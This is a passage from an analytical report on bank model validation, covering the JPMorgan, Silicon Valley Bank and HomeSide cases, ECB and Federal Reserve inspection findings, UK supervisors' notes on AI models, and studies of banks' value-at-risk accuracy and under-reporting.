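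The bank's supervisors later admitted that the April news reports had surprised them. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $300 million to the OCC, $200 million each to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and about $220 million to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. It settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission for another $100 million that October. These penalties totaled about $1.02 billion and covered the whole affair, including the valuations and the weak controls, so they don't show how seriously regulators took the model review in particular.

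### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their money. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. California's banking regulator closed the bank on March 10.

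The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review reports that, by its own measures, the bank had broken its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. The main measure was the economic value of equity, an estimate of the value of the bank's assets minus the value of what it owed. A bank calculates how far this figure would fall if interest rates rose by a set amount, and sets a limit on that fall.

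The calculation depends on duration, a number of years that expresses how sensitive a value is to interest rates. A bond with a duration of four years loses about 4% of its value when rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits have a duration as well, although customers can usually withdraw them at any time. If customers leave their money in low-interest accounts for years, those deposits become more valuable to the bank as rates rise, which offsets losses on its bonds. Roughly,

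Change in equity value = −(D_A × A − D_L × L) × Δr

where A is the value of the assets, L the value of the deposits, D_A and D_L their durations, and Δr the change in interest rates.

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets with a duration of four years, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. If rates rise by two percentage points, the assets lose $8 billion. If the model assumes a deposit duration of one year, a fall in the value of the deposits offsets $1.8 billion of that loss, and equity falls by $6.2 billion, or 62%. If it assumes three years, the offset is $5.4 billion and equity falls by only 26%. If the limit is a 30% fall, the bank can end a serious breach by changing this one assumption, without changing its assets or deposits.

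Silicon Valley Bank did something similar in April 2022, when it dealt with the breach by changing its assumptions about the duration of its deposits instead of reducing the risk. The Federal Reserve calls the assumptions counterintuitive, which seems fair, because rising rates give customers more reason to move their money elsewhere and a bank would normally expect deposits to leave sooner. Over the same period, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and it then adopted less conservative assumptions in those tests. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review gives both changes of assumption as examples of lowering the measured risk without fully addressing the actual risk.

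### Who could have stopped it

The Federal Reserve's summary does not mention a model validator approving or opposing the new deposit assumption, so it is unclear whether anyone independent validated it before the bank used it. The record has more detail about the people around the validators, and it suggests that a validator who objected would have had little support.

The bank had risk managers separate from its business units, but a supervisory letter of April 2020 described this function as immature and short of authority, tools and resources. The chief risk officer left in April 2022, the month of the change, after the bank and its supervisors had concluded that the officer lacked the experience for a bank of its size. A committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran risk management until the bank filled the post in December. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision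 of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, consultants hired in 2020 to find gaps in the bank's risk management had also failed to design an effective program.

Internal audit was also weak. In May 2022 supervisors told the bank that its internal auditors did not sufficiently challenge management or ensure timely analysis of critical risk functions. Internal auditors are supposed to notice when models have not been validated, so a bad assumption could easily have passed through both validation and audit.

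Supervisors had seen signs of trouble. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mentions an internal report for the last quarter of 2021 that noted the bank's breach of its limit on economic value. Examiners identified weaknesses in its management of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but conveyed them only as advice or spoken observations. They made their first formal finding in November 2022, seven months after the change of assumption and four months before the failure, when they told the bank that its interest rate simulations were "not reliable". The bank failed before they carried out a planned downgrade of its market risk rating.

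The bank's managers had little incentive to heed warnings, because through 2022 their pay depended on short-term earnings and returns on equity, with no measure of risk. The board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. When the bank failed, 31 of these findings were still open, about three times as many as at similar banks.

SVB gave outsiders less information as the danger grew. Bloomberg Law's *SVB's 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* reports that the bank dropped the economic value of equity without explanation from its last annual report, published in February 2023. Its outside auditor, KPMG, did not comment on the omission. The measure was voluntary and not part of the audited accounts, but an audit consultant told Bloomberg Law that an auditor should at least ask questions about such a large change.

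Better validation might not have saved the bank. Kupiec (2023), an economist who testified before the Senate Banking Committee, argued that its condition was obvious from the reports that every bank files with regulators. He argued that by early March 2023 anyone could see, without knowledge of its internal models, that it was likely insolvent at market prices and in danger of a run. If so, a validator who rejected the deposit assumption would have told managers something they could have worked out from their own bond portfolio. Managers had already had the right warning from the old model for years. A validator could have preserved that warning but could not have forced the bank to sell its bonds.

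### HomeSide's mortgage servicing rights

In 1998, National Australia Bank bought HomeSide, a Florida mortgage company, and praised its proprietary technology. HomeSide collected monthly payments on other lenders' mortgages for a fee. The right to that fee is an asset, but its value is uncertain because the fee stops when a borrower repays early. HomeSide estimated that value with an internal model.

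A simple formula gives a sense of how such a model behaves. If the fees total F dollars a year, a share λ of borrowers repay each year and r is the interest rate used to discount future income, the rights are worth roughly

Value = F / (r + λ)

In an invented example where the rights earn $100 million in fees, 10% of borrowers repay each year and the discount rate is 8%, the rights are worth about $556 million. Using a 6% discount rate by mistake raises the estimate to $625 million, which is 12.5% too high. But if a fall in interest rates leads 25% of borrowers to repay each year, the true value drops to about $303 million. The model can therefore be badly wrong because someone entered the wrong rate or because borrowers behave differently than expected.

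HomeSide had both problems. National Australia Bank announced a write-down of US$450 million in July 2001 and another of US$1.75 billion in September, according to East & Partners' *US court finds in NAB's favour*. In the bank's *Annual Review 2001*, the chairman explains that the bank sent in a senior team after the first write-down, and that its review uncovered an error in an interest rate assumption. Finextra's *Computer error forces NAB billion dollar write-off* reports that HomeSide had been feeding the wrong rates into the model since 1999, and that the error came to light after the bank hired an outside firm, Cohane Rafferty Securities, to estimate what HomeSide would fetch in a sale. The two accounts may describe the same exercise. The bank then dismissed HomeSide's top staff.

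The bank estimated that the wrong interest rate accounted for US$400 million, less than a quarter of the September write-off, according to The Irish Times' *NAB shares slump on US subsidiary write-down*, although Finextra blames the error for the whole amount. Repeated cuts in US interest rates had also led many more borrowers to refinance than the model predicted. National Australia Bank's *Annual Financial Report 2001* (2001) puts the total loss at A$3.6 billion after tax, but that includes goodwill, the amount by which the purchase price had exceeded the value of HomeSide's identifiable assets. Correcting the interest rate in 1999 would have avoided only part of the loss.

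In these accounts, the first independent people to examine the model found the error. If anyone reviewed it between 1999 and July 2001, neither the chairman nor the press mentions it. The case is therefore weak evidence about how validation fails, but it favors separate review. Within about two months, people who had not built the model and had no reason to defend its results found an error that HomeSide had missed for two years. A firm estimating a sale price also has to consider what a skeptical buyer would pay, which is a good incentive for a reviewer. However, these reviewers arrived after a large write-down and already knew something was wrong, which a validator on a routine visit would not know.

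Shareholders sued in the United States, but the Supreme Court ruled that they had no claim there because they had bought their shares in Australia. The case therefore did not establish why the error had lasted so long.

### Conditions nobody enforced, limits anyone could move

The usual remedy for bad models is more independence, and these cases give it some support. JPMorgan's developer worked for the traders and ran the model himself after its approval. Silicon Valley Bank's risk managers lacked authority, and HomeSide apparently had no effective outside check. But in the first two cases, people outside the business had noticed a serious weakness before most of the damage occurred, and they lacked either influence or the will to use it. The Model Review Group had called JPMorgan's spreadsheets error prone, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew that the bank was over its limit.

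JPMorgan's reviewers could have withheld approval until the unit automated the calculation. By approving the model first, they gave up their best means of getting the work done. Their condition had no deadline or follow-up, so it was little different from unconditional approval. They could also have made the approval expire after, say, 60 days, returning the unit to the old model if the work wasn't finished. The 2011 guidance, issued less than a year earlier, already called for deadlines and restrictions when a bank temporarily exempted a model from validation, and the same idea suits conditional approval.

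Silicon Valley Bank and a unit of JPMorgan both broke risk limits. In each case, a change to the model then removed the breach while the positions stayed the same or grew. The OCC had warned in 2000 that people might alter a model to hide a breach. A change that removes a breach can be justified, because the breach may draw attention to a model that overstates risk. Still, a validator has good reason to be more suspicious of a change when someone benefits from it.

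One inexpensive safeguard is to run the old and new models side by side, as with a vendor's new version, and keep the limit on the old model until a validator can explain the difference. JPMorgan's staff already had both figures in January and compared them in emails. Insisting on a line-by-line explanation of the difference would have given the reviewers a fair chance of finding the formula error, if it was already there. For a deposit assumption, a validator could ask how long deposits actually stayed the last time interest rates rose, and whether the bank's current customers resemble those it had then.

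### What case reports leave out

These cases don't show how often validation works. Investigators write hundreds of pages when a validator misses an error and the bank loses billions, but a bank has no reason to publicize a wrong formula that a validator found and the developer corrected before the model went into use.

The losses at JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank and HomeSide are useful for learning how checks fail, but almost useless for estimating how often they fail. Suppose that banks' models contain 10,000 serious errors, and that one in a hundred of those that validators miss leads to a public loss. If validators catch 90% of the errors, they miss 1,000 and the public hears of ten losses. If they catch only 10%, they miss 9,000 and the public hears of 90. Either way, validation failed in every published case. The number of losses differs, but nobody can use it to calculate the share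 of errors that validators caught without knowing how many errors there were to begin with.

Hindsight also distorts how these cases are judged. A large bank approves many models with reservations, and most of them probably never cause trouble, but the words "error prone" look damning next to a loss of $6.2 billion. If the Model Review Group had attached similar conditions to 50 other models without any harm, its decision in January 2012 would look more like an ordinary risk that turned out badly. A fair judgment would require seeing the group's other conditional approvals, which the bank has not published.

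JPMorgan's task force and the Senate's investigators also had interests that could have affected their reports. The task force consisted of the bank's own managers, assisted by outside lawyers. Its head was also co-chief executive of the bank's corporate and investment banking business by the time he testified to the Senate in March 2013. A bank may prefer to blame a spreadsheet or a few traders in London rather than its senior leaders. In May 2012, Dimon attributed the underestimate of the unit's risk to an inadequate new model, before the bank had found that its traders were misvaluing their positions. The Senate's investigators had no interest in protecting the bank's leaders, and they supported their 300-page report with 600 pages of exhibits. But they too chose which emails to publish, and memorable lines, such as the one about putting pressure on friends, attract attention at a hearing.

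After reviewing its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve attributed weaker supervision partly to a 2018 law and its own policies for applying that law. Kupiec told the Senate that the law had nothing to do with the failure. Vallardes (2023), in testimony prepared for the same date, called for an independent investigation and closer monitoring of banks' interest rate models. In September 2023, the Federal Reserve's inspector general published a separate review, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023), which is required by law after certain bank failures. But Vallardes had also questioned that office's independence, recommending that the Federal Reserve be given an independent inspector general.

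Findings are most credible when they reflect badly on the institution that published them. JPMorgan gained nothing by disclosing that its reviewers had approved a process they distrusted and then failed to check on it. The Federal Reserve likewise had no reason to falsely admit that its examiners noticed weaknesses in three successive years before making a formal finding. Explanations that shift blame to a departed trader, a new law or a computer error need more support from other evidence.

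## What examiners and surveys found about validation in practice

Inspections are better evidence of how often validators catch errors than reports on large losses are, because inspectors examine models in use whether or not the bank has lost money. They can therefore find faults that validators missed or failed to get fixed.

### Two hundred inspections in Europe

Large banks may calculate their capital requirements with their own models if supervisors approve them. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors worried that these models produced different results for reasons unrelated to risk. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises Europe's most significant banks, launched a review in 2016 together with national supervisors. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Inspectors looked at nearly all approved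 models for market risk and for counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a trade fails to pay. For ordinary lending, they selected the most important models.

The ECB gave every inspection team the same methods. ECB staff then checked each draft report, usually with a national supervisor that had not taken part in the visit. Specialists later compared results across banks and in some cases added findings that the on-site teams had missed despite being well staffed and having full access.

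The review produced more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation. The ECB graded each from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high), and about 30% fell into the top two grades. Among investigations of models for households and small businesses, 67% found at least one serious fault in the probability of default (PD), and 95% found one in the loss given default. Many of the PD models were poor at separating risky borrowers from safe ones.

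Supervisors had already approved these models, and the banks had their own validators. Thousands of faults had therefore either gone unnoticed by the validators or remained after the validators reported them, and the totals do not show how many fell into each group. The ECB acknowledged that some findings arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently or because the rules had been unclear, so a validator who had followed the local reading had not necessarily missed a fault.

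The ECB issued or prepared 253 formal decisions, and 74% of them contained at least one limitation, which restricts a model's use or changes its numbers. The ECB estimated that these limitations, together with model changes it approved, would raise risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other assets scaled by their estimated risk, and the bank must hold capital equal to a percentage of the total. The average bank's main capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points. A bank with €15 billion of capital would have roughly the same fall if its risk-weighted assets rose from €100 billion to €105 billion.

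The €275 billion increase fits the argument that the errors left in banks' models tend to understate risk, since users complain less about those. But the ECB's remedies mainly raised capital, because it acted immediately when a fault made capital too low and did not treat a model that made capital too high as equally urgent. Some of the increase probably reflects that policy.

A bank that calculates value-at-risk (VaR) from 250 past days has to decide which loss marks the worst 1%, because 1% of 250 is 2.5 days. It could use the second-worst loss, the third-worst or something in between. Of 31 banks, eight used a definition that led to lower capital than the ECB's simplified approach and eight used a more conservative one, so the banks did not lean toward lower capital on this choice.

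### Faults in the validators' own work

The ECB also examined validation itself. Three parts of the review give a count:

| Part of the review | Banks | Formal findings | Findings on validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General organization of credit models | 55 | 45 | 14 |
| Market risk | 31 | More than 900 | 91 |
| Counterparty credit risk | 8 | 236 | 60 |

The first part of the ECB's review relied on documents, questionnaires and short visits. Validation drew more formal findings than any of the other seven topics. Banks "often" lacked some of the necessary tests or had set no suitable numerical threshold for a bad result. Without a threshold, a validator can decide after a poor backtest that the result is good enough. The ECB also found that validators were not properly independent within the bank's organization, but only in "some cases". Many banks had apparently separated validators from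 developers without making sure that the validators did enough testing.

The results for counterparty credit risk were worse. All eight banks received findings on validation, and five received at least one serious finding. Developers still did most of the backtesting and benchmarking because the work was technical. That can be acceptable if validators review the results critically, as US supervisors also said in 2011. However, the ECB judged that validators at four of the eight banks did not challenge the results enough. Backtests gave unsatisfactory results at five banks, and some banks did not follow up on such results.

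In market risk, five of the 31 banks backtested VaR only for the whole bank, not for individual portfolios. Errors can cancel out at that level because one desk's model may overstate risk while another's understates it. Many banks also failed to define fees and commissions clearly or to remove them from the daily trading result, where they can hide a loss larger than VaR.

The ECB believed that organizational weaknesses contribute less than modeling choices to differences in risk-weighted assets, but said it could not demonstrate this. The two are hard to separate because a weak validator leaves poor modeling choices in place. The ECB still asked banks to strengthen independent validation.

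### The Federal Reserve's own validators

The Federal Reserve had to validate the models in its annual stress test. *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015), from the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, compares the Federal Reserve's validation practice with SR 11-7, its own guidance to banks on validating models. Developers and validators worked in separate groups, though both reported to the same director.

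The validators were about 85 employees from across the Federal Reserve System who reviewed models part-time for two months a year. The inspector general selected about 16% of the main models, favoring the riskier ones, and interviewed two reviewers for each. It held ten interviews, which implies five models out of roughly 30. Even if all 85 reviewers had worked full-time on validation for eight weeks, they would have done as much as about 15 people do in a year, or half a person-year per model.

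Nine of the ten reviewers said their validation had been limited by problems such as poor documentation, late access to data or lack of time. Only three had recorded any limitation in their reports. One team skipped validation of a vendor model because the model was widely used and therefore trusted, and did not record this. The OCC had rejected that argument in 2000. The report form had a section for the model's limitations but none for the limitations of the validation. The Federal Reserve added that section while the inspector general was still writing up the evaluation.

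Developers could also change a model after the reviewers had gone back to their usual jobs. Some reviewers checked these late changes the following year, while others never heard about them. The validation unit itself had found a significantly higher risk of error in models that changed substantially at this stage.

In March 2014 the unit also noted that large banks generally had full-time validators, and it called its own staffing the biggest gap between its practice and theirs. That December it found fundamental weaknesses in how the Federal Reserve governed its stress-test models. When examiners found similar problems at banks, they typically told the banks to deal with them, in some cases immediately.

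Michael Gibson, the Federal Reserve's director of supervision, responded that the inspector general "did not find any mistakes in the validation process" or any problems with the models, according to International Business Times. The claim about the validation process is hard to reconcile with a vendor model that nobody validated. The claim about the models is weak reassurance, because the evaluation compared procedures with guidance and was not meant to test the models.

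### Who decides that a fault can wait

According to the interviews and procedures, the reviewer proposed one of two grades for each finding, and the validation unit could change it to keep grades consistent across models. The unit then passed the finding to the group that oversaw developers. Policy required developers to respond to every top-grade finding before they put the model to use. Reviewers had three weeks to check the resulting changes.

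In practice, the validation requirement was flexible. GAO's *Federal Reserve* (2016) draws on internal documents and interviews with Federal Reserve staff and 19 banking companies. It reports that in the 2015 stress test, the Federal Reserve used models with a total of 24 high-risk findings that developers had not addressed or whose fixes validators had not yet checked. Seventy-one lower-risk findings had also gone unaddressed for at least a year.

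The developers' oversight group could postpone a fix with the director's approval. According to GAO, the accepted reasons were a need to restructure the model, a lack of data, or other priorities. The director could also let developers use a model that the validators had not approved.

Some delay is sensible, because rebuilding part of a model just before the stress test creates the kind of late, unchecked change that worried the inspector general. "Other priorities" is a much weaker reason, because almost any repair competes with other work. Unlike JPMorgan's reviewers, the validators did at least keep track of what remained undone.

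The ECB handled delay better. It also set long deadlines, giving banks 12 to 18 months for more than 40% of the repairs it required. But if a fault made capital too low, the ECB imposed a limitation until it had confirmed the repair. The limitation let the bank keep using the model but gave it a financial reason to finish the repair. Banks could also contest findings, and one avoided a formal decision by producing evidence that settled the decision's only finding.

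GAO's main criticism of the Federal Reserve's models was about how they worked together. Validators reviewed the component models, but the Federal Reserve had not tested how errors in them combined to affect the final result, a bank's capital ratio under stress. If n components each have a typical error of s, and ρ is the correlation between any two errors, the typical error of their sum is

s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

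If each of five components has an error of $1 billion, the total error is $2.2 billion when the errors are independent and $3.9 billion when their correlation is 0.5. Some correlation is likely, because most of the models used other models' estimates as inputs. A validator could approve all five and still know little about how uncertain the capital ratio was.

The Federal Reserve has since acted on these criticisms. By mid-2016 it had a validation group with permanent staff. In 2019 it completed documentation of how the models interact, and by January 2021 it had finished three projects on the sensitivity and uncertainty of the results. In March 2024 it finalized procedures for explaining that uncertainty to its governors. GAO has closed all four of its recommendations on model risk as implemented. A PwC consultant dismissed the 2016 recommendations as "really tweaks" in American Banker's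 *GAO All But Endorses Fed Stress Tests, Dashing Industry Hopes*, but the Fed took more than seven years to implement the last of them. GAO's updates confirm that the new procedures exist, but it is harder to establish whether the models now contain fewer errors.

### Feedback without counts in Britain

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has published less detail about how banks are applying its statement SS1/23. In a letter titled *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, two of its senior supervisors, Gerken and Wallis (2025), told banks to give priority to fixing any shortcomings and said that the quality of the models they submitted for approval would be an important test of progress. A year later, Gerken and Wallis (2026) repeated the instruction about shortcomings in almost the same words, in a letter with the same title. Neither letter gives the number of banks that fell short.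 The repetition suggests little more than that the work was unfinished.

The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the slides from an October 2025 meeting with representatives of 21 firms, describes banks whose policies contradicted their own lists of models. For example, a policy might class every AI model as at least medium in complexity while the list classed them as low. An outsider can find such a mismatch by comparing the two documents. Because banks often scale their checks to a model's rank, the mismatch can leave a complex model with too little scrutiny.

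The PRA also thought that banks monitored AI models too rarely. It noted that some models recalibrate themselves as new data arrive, so checking them every six months may not be enough. A model that a validator approved in January may behave quite differently by June, even though no single change was large enough to trigger a new validation.

Its most technical warning was about popular methods for explaining AI models, such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. The PRA's own research, unpublished at the time, found that these methods can rank inputs wrongly when the inputs are correlated. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are almost identical for every borrower. One model might calculate a risk score as 0.8x₁ and another as 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂. Their predictions will be nearly the same, but an explanation could attribute the score entirely to x₁ in the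 first model and equally to x₁ and x₂ in the second. A validator who used these explanations to judge which facts about borrowers matter could reach different conclusions about two nearly equivalent models.

### What a count of findings measures

The number of findings depends on how thoroughly inspectors look as well as on how many faults there are. The ECB attributed its large total partly to the depth of its inspections. In market risk, its inspectors reported 240 findings on VaR methods and only 17 on internal audit, but the ECB said internal audit was not a main focus, so the low count does not show that the auditors were doing well.

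Inspectors also choose what to examine. The ECB concentrated on the most important lending models and on topics likely to cause unjustified differences between banks. The Federal Reserve's inspector general favored riskier models and those with more serious validation findings. These choices make good use of limited time, but the resulting failure rates probably don't apply to an average model.

Outsiders cannot make the same comparison across US banks, because supervisors keep their findings on individual banks confidential. The public learned about Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings because the bank failed. British supervisors publish common themes without naming banks. Bailey (2025) told banks' finance chiefs, in a letter about their loan-loss accounting, that the findings did not identify any firm or auditor. According to Regulation Tomorrow's (2025) summary of the letter, model risk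 "remains elevated", but readers cannot check this against a particular bank.

Inspections could still answer a question that case reports cannot, namely what share of faults validators catch. For each fault, the inspector would have to record whether the bank's validators had already reported it. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If validators found n₁ faults, inspectors found n₂, and m faults were on both lists, the estimated total is

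N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose validators found 30 faults in a model and inspectors found 24, 18 of them the same. The validators caught 18 of the inspectors' 24 faults, which suggests that they catch about 75% of all faults. The estimated total is then 40, including about four that nobody has found. Inspectors would have to work without seeing the validators' list. Even then, the method would overstate the validators' catch rate, because both groups tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones. But a rough upper limit on that rate would be more useful than another count of faults found.

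### What firms report about staff and vendors

Surveys cover more firms than inspectors can visit, but they rely on what firms choose to report. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the Bank's fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. Participation was voluntary, and firms had until July 31 to respond (PRA, 2026). The regulators ran the survey themselves and do not sell software or advice.

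Outside vendors supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they had in-depth knowledge of these systems, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances. These figures come from 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) also reports the 53% figure. If the same firms answered both questions, at least 5% of them said they had in-depth knowledge but still relied mainly on vendors' assurances.

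About 100 firms completed the survey. If they were a random sample, the true share with in-depth knowledge would probably be between 16% and 32%. But the firms volunteered, and those more active in AI may have been more likely to take part. Firms also have a reason to exaggerate their understanding to their regulator, so the reported 24% may be too high.

In their 2026 letter, Gerken and Wallis told banks not to rely solely on outside suppliers' assurances about resilience, and to do their own testing where possible. Most firms in the survey seem to be some way from doing that for AI. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. An error at one of those suppliers could affect many firms at once, as Equifax's wrong credit scores did.

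Evidence on staffing is thinner. Grant Thornton, a consultancy that advises banks, surveyed firms about the models they use to calculate capital for loans. The firms had between 3 and 75 developers each, and one said its team had doubled in size. A firm with three developers will find it much harder to keep a separate group of validators who understand the models equally well. Staff numbers alone are a poor measure of quality, though, because one complicated model can take more work than a dozen simple ones.

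### The complaint about box-ticking

Banks complain that validation is now expensive work done to satisfy supervisors. In Grant Thornton's survey, 44% of respondents said that their capital models mattered for strategic decisions but mainly served regulatory compliance. Only two firms called the models a key driver of strategy. If a bank hardly uses a model outside its capital calculation, its lending managers have little reason to notice or report errors, and the supervisor may be the only reader interested in the validator's report.

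Supervisors have accepted part of the complaint. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, describes efforts by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the PRA to make it easier to change models. The EBA concluded that routine maintenance need not count as a material change, partly because new minimum values in the capital rules reduce the effect of many refinements. Since January 2026 the PRA has let firms book a slot for an application and checked the quality of the documentation first.

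AI has renewed debate about how banks manage model risk. QA Financial reports that British firms suggested existing methods may not be sustainable as more autonomous systems spread, though several participants in the same discussions praised SS1/23 as a pragmatic way to adopt AI responsibly. One firm in Grant Thornton's survey called the approval process long and costly but credited it with better risk management.

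The European review offers evidence both for and against the view that validation is mostly paperwork. About 70% of the findings were of low or moderate severity, and where banks were free to design their own methods, the ECB often asked for better analysis or documentation instead of a different model. A bank that spent months on such requests could reasonably see them as paperwork. But the other 30% of the findings were serious, and the review led to a large increase in risk-weighted assets, €275 billion. Because that increase came from inspections done after the banks' own validators had finished, it is stronger evidence for the value of outside inspection than for the value of internal validation.

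Paperwork can also serve as a check. The Federal Reserve added a section to a form because its reviewers had left limitations unrecorded. Requiring a reviewer to write "we did not test the vendor's model" gives a manager something to object to before the model goes into use, whereas a box confirming only that someone held an annual review does not.

The costs of validation are easier to measure than the benefits, because a bank knows what it pays its validators but not which losses they prevented. It can, however, count how many findings led to a repair. The Federal Reserve's 71 repeat findings, however accurate, did little good while developers failed to act on them. Enforcing them would have made the validators' work more useful than writing more findings, which would only have added paperwork.

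## Statistical studies of banks' own risk estimates

If validation works, the models that pass it should be accurate, and any remaining errors should not mostly favor the bank. Economists can test both without seeing the validators' reports, by comparing a bank's estimates with later outcomes or with other banks' estimates for the same borrower. These studies measure how far the models' estimates were off, whereas the ECB's inspectors counted faults in approved models. The studies rarely identify who checked the models.

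### Cautious trading models and three bad months

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses daily trading results and value-at-risk (VaR) figures from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. Each bank's VaR was supposed to cover its losses on 99% of days, so losses should have exceeded VaR in about 36 of the roughly 3,640 daily observations. They did so in only 16. At four banks, the average VaR ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss it was meant to estimate.

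Yet the models underestimated risk during the market turmoil of 1998. Fourteen of the 16 breaches fell between August and October of that year, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. With accurate models, the banks would have had about four breaches in those three months and about 33 in the rest of the period, when they had only two. Some of the losses were also far larger than VaR. At one bank, the losses that breached VaR exceeded it by an average of more than four standard deviations of the bank's daily results. Under a normal distribution, a loss even one standard deviation beyond VaR occurs on only 0.04% of days.

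A validator who looked only at total breaches would have misjudged these banks. One had six breaches in 581 days, almost exactly the intended 1%, but five of them came in the three bad months, enough to take it out of the regulators' green zone. Another had no breaches because its VaR, the most overstated of the group, was more than three times too high. The regulatory backtest penalizes only an excess of breaches, so it does not penalize a bank for overstating its VaR.

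Berkowitz and O'Brien also built a rival model that knew nothing about what the banks held. It used only each bank's past trading results, and it belonged to a family called GARCH, in which a large surprise today raises the forecast of tomorrow's volatility:

σ²(t) = ω + θ × u²(t − 1) + φ × σ²(t − 1)

Here σ(t) is the forecast standard deviation for day t, u(t − 1) is the previous day's surprise, and ω, θ and φ are numbers estimated from the data. VaR is then 2.33 × σ(t) minus the expected profit. This simple benchmark gave a lower average VaR than the bank's own model at five of the six banks and had breaches on about 1% of days. At four of the five banks that had breaches in the crisis, it raised VaR by between 80% and 250% compared with the preceding three months. The banks' own models changed it by between −20% and +30%. But the benchmark's breaches also clustered, and a bank cannot use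 the benchmark to estimate the effect of selling a position.

Much of the banks' caution came from leaving fee income out of VaR while including it in the trading results and, at some banks, from adding up the VaRs of separate desks. Deducting each bank's average profit brought the breach rate close to 1% but made the clustering of breaches worse. If two desks have VaRs of $6 million and $8 million and their results are independent and normally distributed, their combined VaR is √(6² + 8²), or $10 million, but adding the two gives $14 million. Regulators required banks to add the VaRs when they estimated desks separately. They also required banks to use at least a year of data on volatility, which slowed the models' response to a crisis.

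Six banks and one market crisis are a small sample, but later studies found a similar pattern. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that large banks' VaRs were highly conservative before the financial crisis of 2007–09, but that breaches were excessive and clustered during it. GARCH models were again the most accurate in the crisis. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis* (Tran, Gilder and Joseph) used data from seven banks for 2001 to 2014 and found that internal models tended to overstate VaR.

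A VaR that is too high raises the bank's capital requirement, so none of this looks like bias in the bank's favor. It suggests instead that validators tolerated a known weakness for a long time. In 1998, a benchmark that one analyst could have built from the bank's own results showed that VaR responded too slowly, and the same weakness appeared a decade later. The rules were partly responsible, but a validator could still have reported the weakness.

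### Lower estimates when capital was short

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) looked for bias that appears only when a bank has something to gain, which an average can hide. They collected 497 quarterly observations of VaR and breaches from the public filings of 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A correct 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The average was 0.54 over the whole period, but it was 0.09 in 2002–06, 1.52 in 2007–09 and 0.15 in 2010–13.

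The capital rule of the time gave banks a reason to report a low VaR. In simplified form, the capital for trading risk was

Capital = k × √10 × one-day VaR

where √10 converts a one-day figure to ten days and k was 3 for a bank with up to four breaches in the past year, rising to 4 for a bank with ten or more. Suppose that a bank's true one-day VaR is $50 million. If it reports honestly, it needs $474 million of capital. If it reports 25% less, it needs $356 million. With normally distributed results, it can then expect about ten breaches a year, so k rises to 4 and the requirement returns to $474 million. The bank has saved $119 million of capital for a year and afterward needs no more than an honest bank would, unless its supervisor also makes it replace the model.

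That saving is worth most to a bank that is short of capital. Begley and colleagues therefore tested whether a bank's ratio of equity to assets predicted breaches in the following quarter. They compared each bank with its own average, which removes lasting differences in modeling skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes shocks common to all banks. When equity was one standard deviation lower, the bank had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, an increase more than twice the size of the sample average. Greater risk-taking does not explain this, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher VaR, and losses should still exceed it on only one day in a hundred.

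A more innocent explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the crisis, so their equity fell and their models failed at the same time. To separate the two explanations, the paper uses the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four breaches in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five has already attracted scrutiny and has less reason to avoid another. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. This evidence is only suggestive, because breaches come in clusters and a bank that has just had its fifth is probably going through a bad period anyway. The reported VaR itself provides stronger evidence. It normally rises after markets become more volatile, and it rose less when a bank had little equity.

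The sample is small and includes only banks that published enough detail, but chance or general incompetence do not easily explain the pattern across equity levels. A validator could look for the same pattern in one bank by plotting the VaR model's response to volatility against the bank's capital.

Backtesting should also lead banks to correct their models. Sizova's working paper *Banks' Next Top Model* (2022) covers the changes to risk models that 17 banks reported from 2002 to 2019. Banks with more past breaches were less likely to report switching to a model that would raise their capital requirement. The data come from the banks' own disclosures, so some corrections may be missing. But if the finding is right, many banks saw that their VaR was too low and did not take the obvious step of adopting a model that would raise it.

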